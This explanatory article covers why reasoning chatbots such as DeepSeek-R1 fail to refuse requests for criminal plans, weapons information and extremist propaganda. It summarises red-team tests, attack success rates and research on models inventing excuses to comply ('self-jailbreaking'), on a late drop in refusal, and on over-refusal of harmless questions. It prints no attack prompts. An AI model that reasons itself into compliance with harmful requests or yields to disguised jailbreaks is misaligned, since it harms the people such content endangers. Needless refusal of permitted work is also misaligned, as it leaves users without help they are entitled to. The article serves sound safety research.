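# Reasoning Chatbots and Requests for Criminal Plans, Weapons Information and Extremist Propaganda

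## How reasoning chatbots are built and taught to refuse

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 helped make these models widely known, as did R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Other AI companies soon released their own. Companies train these chatbots to refuse some requests, including requests for help planning a crime, instructions for making illegal weapons, and text to recruit people into a terrorist group. Since January 2025, testers have still got such material from some reasoning chatbots, and researchers disagree about why. Some think that learning to reason weakens refusal, while others think it can strengthen refusal if the model learns to reason about the rules. Some researchers doubt that training alone will ever be enough and want safeguards outside the model.

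### From text predictor to chatbot

All of these chatbots start as programs that predict text. During pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model underneath R1 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on how it trained R1.

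This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions look like that. It has not been trained to treat text as a request that it should answer or decline. But it has learned a good deal about chemistry, crime and extremist movements, because people write about all of them.

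Turning this into a chatbot takes further training, on a much smaller scale than pretraining. OpenAI set out the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). People then ranked different answers from the model, and the company trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert estimates that this took roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Human judges preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

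The final step maximises E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). E[r] is the average score from the reward model, and the KL term measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities (π) have drifted from those of the model it started as (π_ref). The number β sets how heavily this drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly.

Refusal training uses the same machinery. A refusal is a response that declines a request and supplies none of the harmful content. Some of the demonstrations pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and in the rankings a refusal beats a harmful answer. What the model acquires is therefore a learned tendency, and it extends to new cases only as far as the model generalises from the old ones. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, trace many failures to exactly this. The model never sees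 the rules, only examples from which it has to work them out, and an ordinary chatbot has to respond at once however awkward the case. (Their remedy, deliberative alignment, trains a model to recall and reason over written rules before it answers.)

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks generally succeed when a request looks different enough from the training examples that the model's training to refuse doesn't carry over to it.

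### Adding the chain of thought

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes intermediate text called its chain of thought. Users could already get something similar from ordinary chatbots by asking them to work step by step, but a reasoning model does it unprompted. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as T, A = M(x, C), meaning that the model M takes a prompt x and its context C and produces thoughts T and an answer A. Apart from a few experimental designs, they see no obvious difference in structure between reasoning models and earlier chat models; the difference is in the training.

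That training relies on problems whose answers a simple program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, used a simple form of this method. The developers gave a base model a question and sampled 16 attempts at it. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. The developers then calculated each attempt's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and each gets a reward of 1, leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of steps. The model's score on AIME,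 an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. During training, its chains of thought also grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts.

That reward doesn't take harm into account. It is given for correct answers, and the developers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained. For the finished R1, they added safety training at a later stage. They collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a safety reward model, which scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. But according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the general data, which includes the safety prompts, was used only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. The developers had found that longer training against this kind of reward model could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the behaviour doesn't improve.

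Developers make most smaller reasoning models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model learns to imitate the stronger model's chains of thought as well as its answers. DeepSeek made six such models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning other companies' models on about 800,000 examples. According to Lambert, these examples came from a checkpoint that had not yet been through the final training stage with the safety reward, and about three quarters of them were reasoning problems. A distilled model can copy only the refusals in its examples, and any other refusals come from the model it started as. The six starting models differed a good deal. The largest was a Llama chat model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, while the smallest was a model specialised in mathematics.

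### What a safety filter consists of

People use "safety filter" for anything that stops harmful output, whether it is inside the model or around it. Trained refusal is inside the model. A company can also add classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. The service can then block a question before the chatbot sees it or withhold an answer after the chatbot has written it. The company can also act against accounts, for instance by suspending a user who keeps asking for attack plans. Unlike trained refusal and classifiers, account action is based on a person's behaviour over time, not just in one conversation.

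In DeepSeek's official service, a second model reviews suspect conversations against written standards, and the service can withdraw an answer that fails. To measure the effect of this outer layer, the company put 1,120 risky questions to R1, in Chinese and English, and had a version of GPT-4o grade the results. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the questions on its own and 8.5 per cent with the outer layer. Flat rejections rose from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent. Because rejections rose more than unsafe answers fell, the outer layer on balance also blocked answers that the grader would have counted as safe, for about five in every hundred questions. DeepSeek ran this test itself, but the results help explain why two people who both say they "tested R1" can report quite different things.

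R1 is an open-weight model, which means its parameters are public and anyone can run or alter it. When someone downloads such a model, the trained refusal is the only safeguard that comes with it. The classifiers and the power to suspend accounts stay with the company that runs the official service, so *DeepSeek-R1* advises anyone who builds a service on the model to add similar safeguards. Private users do not have to add them, and they can also weaken or erase the trained refusal through further training (guardrail removal).

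### The outputs at issue and their lawful neighbours

A criminal plan is a set of directions specific enough to help someone commit an offence or escape the consequences. Crime fiction describes many offences but contains few plans in this sense, because a writer can make a poisoning believable without giving a method that would actually work. A passage that could be used as instructions outside the story still counts as a criminal plan.

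Illegal weapons information means instructions for making, obtaining or modifying a weapon that the law forbids the person to have. Chemistry teaching shares vocabulary with it. A teacher explains why some compounds are unstable or why a nerve agent stops the breathing muscles, but a student who understands this still has no procedure for making these substances.

Recruitment propaganda is text written to draw readers into a violent extremist movement or incite them to violence on its behalf. Scholars of extremism, content moderators and teachers have to quote such text, classify it and explain its appeal. Separating acceptable requests from harmful ones is harder for propaganda than for instructions, because the persuasive text is itself harmful and a realistic example written for study reads the same as one written for use.

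OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour, which Guan and colleagues print in part, judge content by what it does. They allow classification, summary and historical description of wrongdoing, but disallow advice or instructions that help someone plan or carry it out, and they expressly name the manufacture of harmful weapons. The same rules treat extremism as a separate category. Besides full compliance and refusal, they provide for a safe completion, an answer that is as helpful as the safety rules allow. A novelist and a poisoner can still type the same sentence, so the model can't tell from the text alone which of them is asking.

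Whether a harmful answer has any effect in the world is a separate question, and it depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to what a person could have found or done without it. An answer that repeats a library book provides almost no uplift, however alarming it reads, while one that corrects a mistake that would have made a plan fail may provide a great deal.

### Counting failures

The usual measure of a chatbot's safety is the attack success rate, the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful requests in the test. A "successful attack" here means only that a test request got a harmful answer. Careful graders also count hedged compliance, where a response opens with a refusal or a warning and then supplies the harmful content. DeepSeek's review standards, for example, treat harmful content as a violation even when it comes with a disclaimer.

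Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a chatbot declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Its rate is the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refuses. *XSTest* (2023), an early test suite for over-refusal, includes safe prompts that contain alarming words and unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt is about how to terminate a Python process, which means stopping a running program. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent of the safe prompts. Nearly all of those refusals were responses to questions about the private details of fictional characters, and GPT-4 refused 52 per cent of such questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts.

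Neither rate means much without the other. Take a test of ten requests, five harmful and five harmless, and four imaginary chatbots.

| Chatbot | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Discerning | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
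| Jumpy | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20% | 60% |

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but is useless. A chatbot that refuses only harmful requests can have the same attack success rate as one that also refuses harmless requests, even though only the first is good at telling them apart.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, can measure the difference. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply it to chatbots in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes about 0.84. Discriminability, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, is d′ = z(H) − z(FA).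 Readiness to refuse is measured by c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], where a lower c means the model refuses more readily. The discerning chatbot has a d′ of about 1.68 and a c of 0, while the jumpy one has a d′ of about 0.59 and a c of about −0.55.

They ran 13 real models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Models differed greatly in d′. The instructions mostly changed c, which averaged 0.55 when they stressed answering and 0.30 when they stressed refusing, and shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. So when a company adds a stern safety instruction and the chatbot's attack success rate drops, the most likely explanation is that the chatbot now refuses more requests of every kind.

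Actual test results show the same trap. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.94 out of 1 on harmless questions and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.93. But on a test of resistance to the most effective known jailbreaks, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.05 and o1 scored 0.88.

The size and content of a test also matter. In a test of five harmful requests, one answer changes the attack success rate by 20 percentage points. Gupta and Tanwisuth could send 850 requests to each open-weight model but only 28 to 30 to each of the three leading commercial ones, so one answer from a commercial model changes its rate by at least three points. A rate also combines everything the test counts as harmful. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, R1 without its outer layer scored 35 out of 100 for safety. DeepSeek blamed questions about intellectual property for much of the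 gap with other models, because R1 would write out copyrighted song lyrics. With the chain of thought hidden, the score was 58.

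## The DeepSeek-R1 tests of 2025

### Two alarms on one day

On 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, two security companies announced that the model had done badly in their safety tests.

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells safeguards for corporate AI systems, red-teamed R1, which means it tried to make the system fail so that someone could fix the failures. Its testers disguised harmful requests, and in a more advanced version a program kept revising each request based on R1's replies. According to Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), 45 per cent of these tests produced harmful content. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) listed criminal planning guides, illegal weapons information and extremist propaganda among the results, and said that R1 had drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations. It also said that R1 was 11 times more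 likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output.

Both figures describe the same set of tests, so if R1 failed 45 per cent of the time and o1 failed one eleventh as often, o1's rate was about 4 per cent. The same calculation gives about 7.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 18 per cent for GPT-4o. The tests also covered hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, so the 45 per cent isn't a rate for plans, weapons and propaganda alone. Enkrypt AI named criminal planning, guns, illegal weapons and controlled substances as R1's weakest areas, but not extremism.

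Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 prompts drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench, using a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. The program succeeded every time, an attack success rate of 100 per cent, and the test cost less than $50. SecurityWeek reported that attacks succeeded on 26 per cent of the prompts against OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, and on between 36 and 96 per cent against the other models. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

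### What the testers counted

Enkrypt AI did not state how many requests it sent or how it decided that an answer was harmful. The missing number matters most for the "11 times" claim, which compares R1's failure rate with o1's very small one. If the company ran 100 tests on each model, o1 failed about four, and two more o1 failures would have cut the ratio from 11 to 7.5 with no change in R1's results.

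The examples in the report also raise doubts about the grading. The title and introduction of the one recruitment text that Enkrypt AI printed are about understanding and countering recruitment. The text describes in general terms how violent groups win people over, and it condemns them for it. A lecturer could hand out something similar in a course on extremism. It doesn't invite the reader to join anything, so it isn't propaganda if that word means text written to draw readers into a movement. Enkrypt AI may have left out worse answers, though, and a recruiter might find a description of other recruiters' methods useful.

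The report's chemical example has the same problem. It comes from a separate set of tests on chemical, biological and cyber topics, in which 13 per cent of attempts succeeded. R1 explained how mustard gas damages DNA but gave no procedure for making it. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* includes the caveat that scientists have known about the gas's interactions with DNA for years. If Enkrypt AI counted many answers like these as failures, its rates overstate how much usable help R1 gave.

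Cisco was more open about its method. Its researchers set the models to give their most repeatable output, used software to detect refusals, and had people verify the jailbreaks. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but if R1's true failure rate had been below 94 per cent, it would have failed all 50 less than one time in twenty.

The 100 per cent figure describes how well R1 resists a persistent attacker, because Cisco counted a prompt as a failure if the program found a jailbreak for it. R1 may well refuse an ordinary user who types a harmful question once. Cisco also measured only whether R1 complied with the request, not whether its instructions would have worked.

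Other security companies reported different failure rates. Qualys (2025) ran 891 assessments on a DeepSeek model and reported that it failed 61 per cent. AppSOC put R1's failure rate under jailbreaks at 91 per cent, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. Each company chose its own requests and ways of disguising them, so they were not all measuring the same failure rate. Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks that unfold over a conversation.

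All of these companies sell AI security, so they have a reason to publicise alarming results and withhold dull ones. In the summary of its results, Cisco recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails and noted that its test resembled the one in its own product, AI Defense. However, DeepSeek's own figures for the model alone don't look much better, so the companies' commercial interest isn't a good reason to discount the whole episode.

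### R1 with and without its outer layer

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when it published a safety assessment with its R1 paper in *Nature*. Its researchers combined the 1,120 risky questions from their earlier test with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o again graded the answers, this time as safe, unsafe or rejected. On a sample, more than 95 per cent of its labels agreed with human judgements. The table gives the main results from *DeepSeek-R1*, in per cent.

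| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with outer layer | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with outer layer | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |

On its own, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of the jailbroken questions, closer to Cisco's result than to Enkrypt AI's. With the outer layer, the rate was 4.3 per cent, lower than o1's. This was a 20-fold reduction, almost twice the gap that Enkrypt AI reported between R1 and o1. The outer layer achieved it mostly by refusing outright, so users whose questions triggered it would seldom have received even a careful answer. Neither Enkrypt AI nor Cisco stated whether it had tested the bare model or DeepSeek's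 official service, but their high failure rates suggest that they tested the bare model.

This also makes the comparison with o1 less fair than it looks. OpenAI has never published o1's parameters, so outsiders can test it only through a service that OpenAI controls. DeepSeek's researchers therefore treated the results for other companies' models as the combined effect of trained refusal and any safeguards around the model. Comparing o1's 12.1 per cent with R1's 85.9 per cent means comparing a whole service with a model tested outside its service.

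DeepSeek interpreted its own figures generously, concluding that R1's built-in safety was moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That holds for direct questions and for a version of the test translated into 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o 75.2. It doesn't hold under jailbreaks, where R1's unsafe rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's. DeepSeek also wrote that R1 did exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour, a category that includes violence and terrorism. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6 per cent of the direct questions in that category with the outer layer and 28.9 per cent without it, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

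DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more workable.

The US government published its own results at the end of the same month. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the benchmarks measured performance, but CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it responded to 94 per cent of these requests and the American models to 8 per cent.

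CAISI says it ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models rather than using the company's service, so its 94 per cent figure again applies to a model without its outer layer. CAISI has no product to sell, but it did have a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A sceptic could reasonably discount that language, but the jailbreak result is harder to dismiss because DeepSeek itself had reported 85.9 per cent for the original R1 less than two weeks earlier.

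### Whether reasoning was to blame

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation. Distillation can't have weakened R1 itself, because DeepSeek used it only for the smaller models.

Cisco's results are also evidence against the idea that reasoning in general was at fault. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only other reasoning model in the comparison, had the lowest failure rate. Meta's Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, failed on 96 per cent of the 50 prompts, according to Futurism, while R1 failed on all of them.

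OpenAI's outer safeguards may account for some of o1-preview's success. But CAISI also tested gpt-oss, a reasoning model with public parameters, and anyone who downloads it gets no outer safeguards either. CAISI's announcement gave only one jailbreak figure for the American models, 8 per cent. If that is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss can't have failed more than 32 per cent of the time, even if the other three never failed, which would still be far below R1-0528's 94 per cent. It seems, then, that a developer can train a reasoning model to refuse much more reliably than R1 did.

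The best evidence that reasoning makes a chatbot less safe comes from DeepSeek itself. The company built V3, which is not a reasoning model, and R1, which is, on the same base model. Without the outer layer, jailbreaks got unsafe answers 36.4 per cent of the time from V3 and 85.9 per cent of the time from R1. Most of that difference must come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining.

Reasoning training is an obvious possible cause of R1's weaker safety, but R1 and V3 also differed in their instruction tuning and other reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek added R1's safety reward only near the end of training. To measure how much reasoning contributed, researchers would have to add it to a model while holding the safety training fixed, which some have since tried to do.

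*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the weak safeguards to the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. However, a failure rate can't establish a motive, and DeepSeek did do some safety training. Results also vary among Chinese developers. In July 2026 NIST published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which found it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had evaluated.

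Most of these results fit the explanation that DeepSeek's safety training taught R1 to recognise plainly worded harmful requests but did little to prepare it for disguised ones. Reasoning training may have made this weakness worse. The gap between V3 and R1 is a good reason to suspect it did, but this is a single comparison between two models from one developer that differ in several ways.

### The models that replaced R1

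R1 is now an old model. DeepSeek followed it with R1-0528 and V3.1 in 2025 and V4 Pro in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capability and cost. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

In early 2025, reporters and security researchers found that R1 refused direct requests for harmful content but complied when testers used simple jailbreaks, according to Tech Monitor. V4 Pro appears to follow a similar but more extreme pattern. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of V4 Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but low-skilled attackers using jailbreaks succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time in every area tested.

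## The view that learning to reason weakens refusal

### Before and after reasoning training

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 differ in too many ways to show what reasoning training does to refusal. A better experiment is to take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, train it to reason about subjects unrelated to safety, and compare its responses to the same harmful requests before and after training. Several groups have run versions of this experiment on small open-weight models, and the models usually become much worse at refusing.

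The s1.1 models are the clearest example. Their developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of chat models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 1,000 worked solutions to science, mathematics and puzzle problems. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested three sizes of s1.1 and six other reasoning models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and compared them with the models they were built from. They used the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT set, without disguising them. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95 per cent of the requests, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for the original models.

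Those rates depend on a broad definition of "harmful". GPT-5 graded each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (complete and expert instructions), and Yong and Bach counted any answer that scored 2 or more as harmful. An answer scores 2 if it is mostly unhelpful but contains one non-trivial detail, or if it gives only vague guidance. So an attack success rate of 60 per cent doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the requests got a workable plan. But the low threshold can't explain the increase, because the original models stayed below 5 per cent under the same threshold. When Yong and Bach looked closely at 102 chains of thought that had gone wrong, about nine in ten of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 scored 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details and some gaps.

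They also fixed the length of the chain of thought at 500 tokens, which is only a few paragraphs. Reasoning models often write far more, and it isn't obvious whether longer thinking would have produced more refusals or fewer.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied more kinds of behaviour and training. Their main set had five chat models and ten reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models were fine-tuned on worked solutions (the s1.1 family again), three were trained with reinforcement learning, and four were DeepSeek's distilled models. They measured safety with harmful requests from the HADES collection, which covers violence, fraud and self-harm among other subjects. The safety score (100 per cent minus the attack success rate) fell from 80 per cent for the chat models to 20 per cent for the reasoning models.

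That result is weaker evidence than the s1.1 result. Kini and colleagues included only the distilled models in their safety comparison, and they don't report a safety score for each model. They also compared DeepSeek's smallest distilled model with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general chat model, although DeepSeek had built the distilled model from one specialised in mathematics. At least that pair, then, doesn't show the same model before and after training, and the mathematics model may never have refused some of the requests that the distilled model fails to refuse.

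Their other tests cover all three kinds of training. The table gives averages in per cent. The reinforcement learning average in the last row is calculated from the results for the individual models.

| Measure | Chat models | Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score when told not to be toxic | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
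| Refusals of harmless questions about ethics | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Private details leaked after examples of declining | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

The results vary a lot with the kind of training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions did the most damage on three of the four measures but none on stereotyping, and the distilled models protected private details better than the chat models. The summary chart in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* shows a fall on every measure, but it switches between kinds of training, showing the one that did worst on every measure except safety.

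After reasoning training, these models refused more harmless questions about ethics, which is evidence against the view that such training simply makes models more compliant. The answer format may explain some of the increase, because the models had to answer only "wrong" or "not wrong". The smallest s1.1 model "refused" every short ethics question without examples and none after seeing five, which suggests that it needed the examples to produce an answer in the required format. However, the larger s1.1 models kept refusing most of the questions even with examples.

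The same small s1.1 model also got worse at mathematics. It solved 42.4 per cent of the problems in the standard MATH500 test, while the chat model solved 49.8 per cent. DeepScaleR, a model of the same size that learned through reinforcement learning, solved 87.2 per cent and had a much smaller increase in toxicity. If better reasoning damaged a model's behaviour, DeepScaleR should have had the larger increase. For these two models, crude training seems to explain the damage better.

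Other experiments vary the amount of thinking without changing the model. According to Yong and Bach, *SafeChain* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, found that forcing reasoning models to answer without thinking made them substantially safer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues also forced models to answer immediately, by cutting off the chain of thought at earlier and earlier points and inserting the marker that ends it. The models refused more often. So at least part of the ability to refuse remains after reasoning training, and something about the chain of thought interferes with it.

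### Overwriting the tendency to refuse

The simplest explanation is that reasoning training overwrites refusal. Fine-tuning a model on mathematics adjusts the same parameters that earlier safety training had set. Worked solutions also always end in an answer, so every example trains the model to comply with a request rather than refuse it. Yong and Bach cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning ordinary chatbots on harmless material weakened their refusals, so the effect doesn't depend on anything special about reasoning.

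Kini and colleagues tried to measure the overwriting through KL divergence, the same quantity that developers use as a penalty when they train chatbots on human preferences. For a prompt x, they compared the reasoning model's distribution of responses, P, with the chat model's, Q:

D(P‖Q) = E[log P(y|x) − log Q(y|x)], averaged over responses y that the reasoning model writes.

D is zero if the two models behave identically. On harmless ethics questions, D was 19 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, 27 for the distilled model and 410 for the model fine-tuned on worked solutions. For comparison, turning the original base model into a chat model had produced a D of 9. The fine-tuned model, which had drifted furthest, also had the worst results on those questions.

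This is suggestive, but drift is a blunt measure. For a response made up of thoughts T and an answer A, the total divergence is the sum of two parts:

D(T, A) = D(T) + E[D(A|T)].

The chat model hardly ever writes long chains of thought, so D(T) will be large for any reasoning model, including one that refuses perfectly. Many small differences also add up over a long response. Kini and colleagues explain this and call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. They also measured drift only in models with 1.5 billion parameters, and not on the harmful requests from HADES, so their figures can't show that drift weakened refusal on those requests.

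Yong and Bach have more direct evidence. To find a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text) that separates complying from refusing, they gave the original Qwen model pairs of opposite instructions, one to help and one to refuse, and took the difference between the resulting activations. They then measured how far each model's activations pointed in that direction at the last token of a harmful request. The original model's activations pointed strongly towards refusing and s1.1's strongly towards complying. The chain of thought had not yet begun at that token, so s1.1 must already have been inclined to comply.

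Reasoning training had not, however, erased the models' knowledge of what is harmful. Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models to label the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, and the models labelled between 95 and 99 per cent correctly. If overwriting is the explanation, it affects only the tendency to act on that knowledge.

### Reasoning towards a yes

Yong and Bach argue that overwriting explains only part of why refusal weakens. In many of the failures they report, the chain of thought starts with a statement that the request is illegal or dangerous. The model then supplies an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned, or treats the request as hypothetical, and answers it. They call this self-jailbreaking because the model produces the kind of excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to provide.

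Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find self-jailbreaking in chains of thought, and checked its labels against 250 chains of thought that they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 was right in 93.9 per cent of the cases it labelled as self-jailbreaking, and it caught 93 per cent of the actual cases. It found self-jailbreaking in 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85 per cent of those cases, the chain of thought also included a correct statement that the request was harmful. The developers of s1.1 hadn't trained it to make excuses, and Yong and Bach didn't find any of the typical phrases in its training data.

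Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses affect the model's answer or merely precede one it would have given anyway. They paused the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and, keeping the earlier text the same, made it rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse. They also measured a second direction in the model's activations, which tracks how harmful the request appears to be. Over the 102 hand-labelled cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1, which is within the margin of error. When the researchers artificially raised perceived harmfulness again after the excuse, the model refused more often.

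So the excuses help cause the harmful answers, at least in s1.1-7B, the model that Yong and Bach studied most closely. But they can't be the whole explanation, because even in the worst-affected models, about 40 per cent of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought without any self-jailbreaking. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may account for these.

### Losing refusal just before the answer

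Yin and colleagues found something different. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether a refusal is coming. At each token, the probe computes

P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at that point, w and b are values learned from 256 examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It was more than 95 per cent accurate on average on examples that it hadn't seen. The researchers then followed this refusal score from the start of a harmful request to the end of the chain of thought.

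In the models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose to about the same level as in models that refuse reliably and stayed there for most of the thinking. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which contain little more than the standard marker that ends the chain of thought. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It was steeper in the deeper layers of the network. Models that did well on the tests had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

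The closing marker is nearly identical every time, so something earlier in the conversation must cause the drop. In these networks, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so Yin and colleagues fed each head's output into the probe separately. Most heads had little effect or favoured refusal, but a few pushed strongly against it. Switching off about 3 per cent of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10 per cent. The researchers do not recommend this as a fix, because the same heads may have other useful functions and switching off too many can make the model produce nonsense.

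The probe may detect dangerous subjects as well as refusals, because its examples of refusals were responses to harmful requests, while its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. The high score during the thinking may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition that the request is harmful, rather than progress towards a refusal. The experiment with the heads is more convincing than the curve because it changed what the models wrote.

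The two accounts partly conflict. In Yong and Bach's analysis of s1.1-7B, the request gradually comes to look less harmful as excuses accumulate during the thinking, whereas in Yin and colleagues' results, the refusal score stays high until the very end. The two studies measured different quantities, mostly in different models, so they could both be right.

The difference affects how well monitoring the chain of thought would work. If excuses are the main problem, a second model could spot them there and stop the answer. If refusal disappears in the last few tokens, the chain of thought may look fine even when the answer is harmful.

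Both accounts can explain why skipping the thinking helps the model refuse. Without a chain of thought, the model can't write excuses for complying, and the harmful attention heads have less earlier text to draw on. Skipping the thinking may also help because the conversation then looks more like the ones in which the model originally learned to refuse, so that training may carry over better.

### Harm in the thoughts and in the details

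A reasoning model can also do harm when it refuses a request. If it works through a dangerous method in its chain of thought before refusing, anyone who can read the chain of thought has the method. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can always read its chain of thought. R1's safety score on HarmBench was much better with the chain of thought hidden.

Most of the experiments in this section would miss such cases. Yong and Bach graded only the final answers, as did Kini and colleagues, who list this as a limitation. This is reasonable for a service that hides the thoughts from its users, but for downloadable models it means the published attack success rates may be too low.

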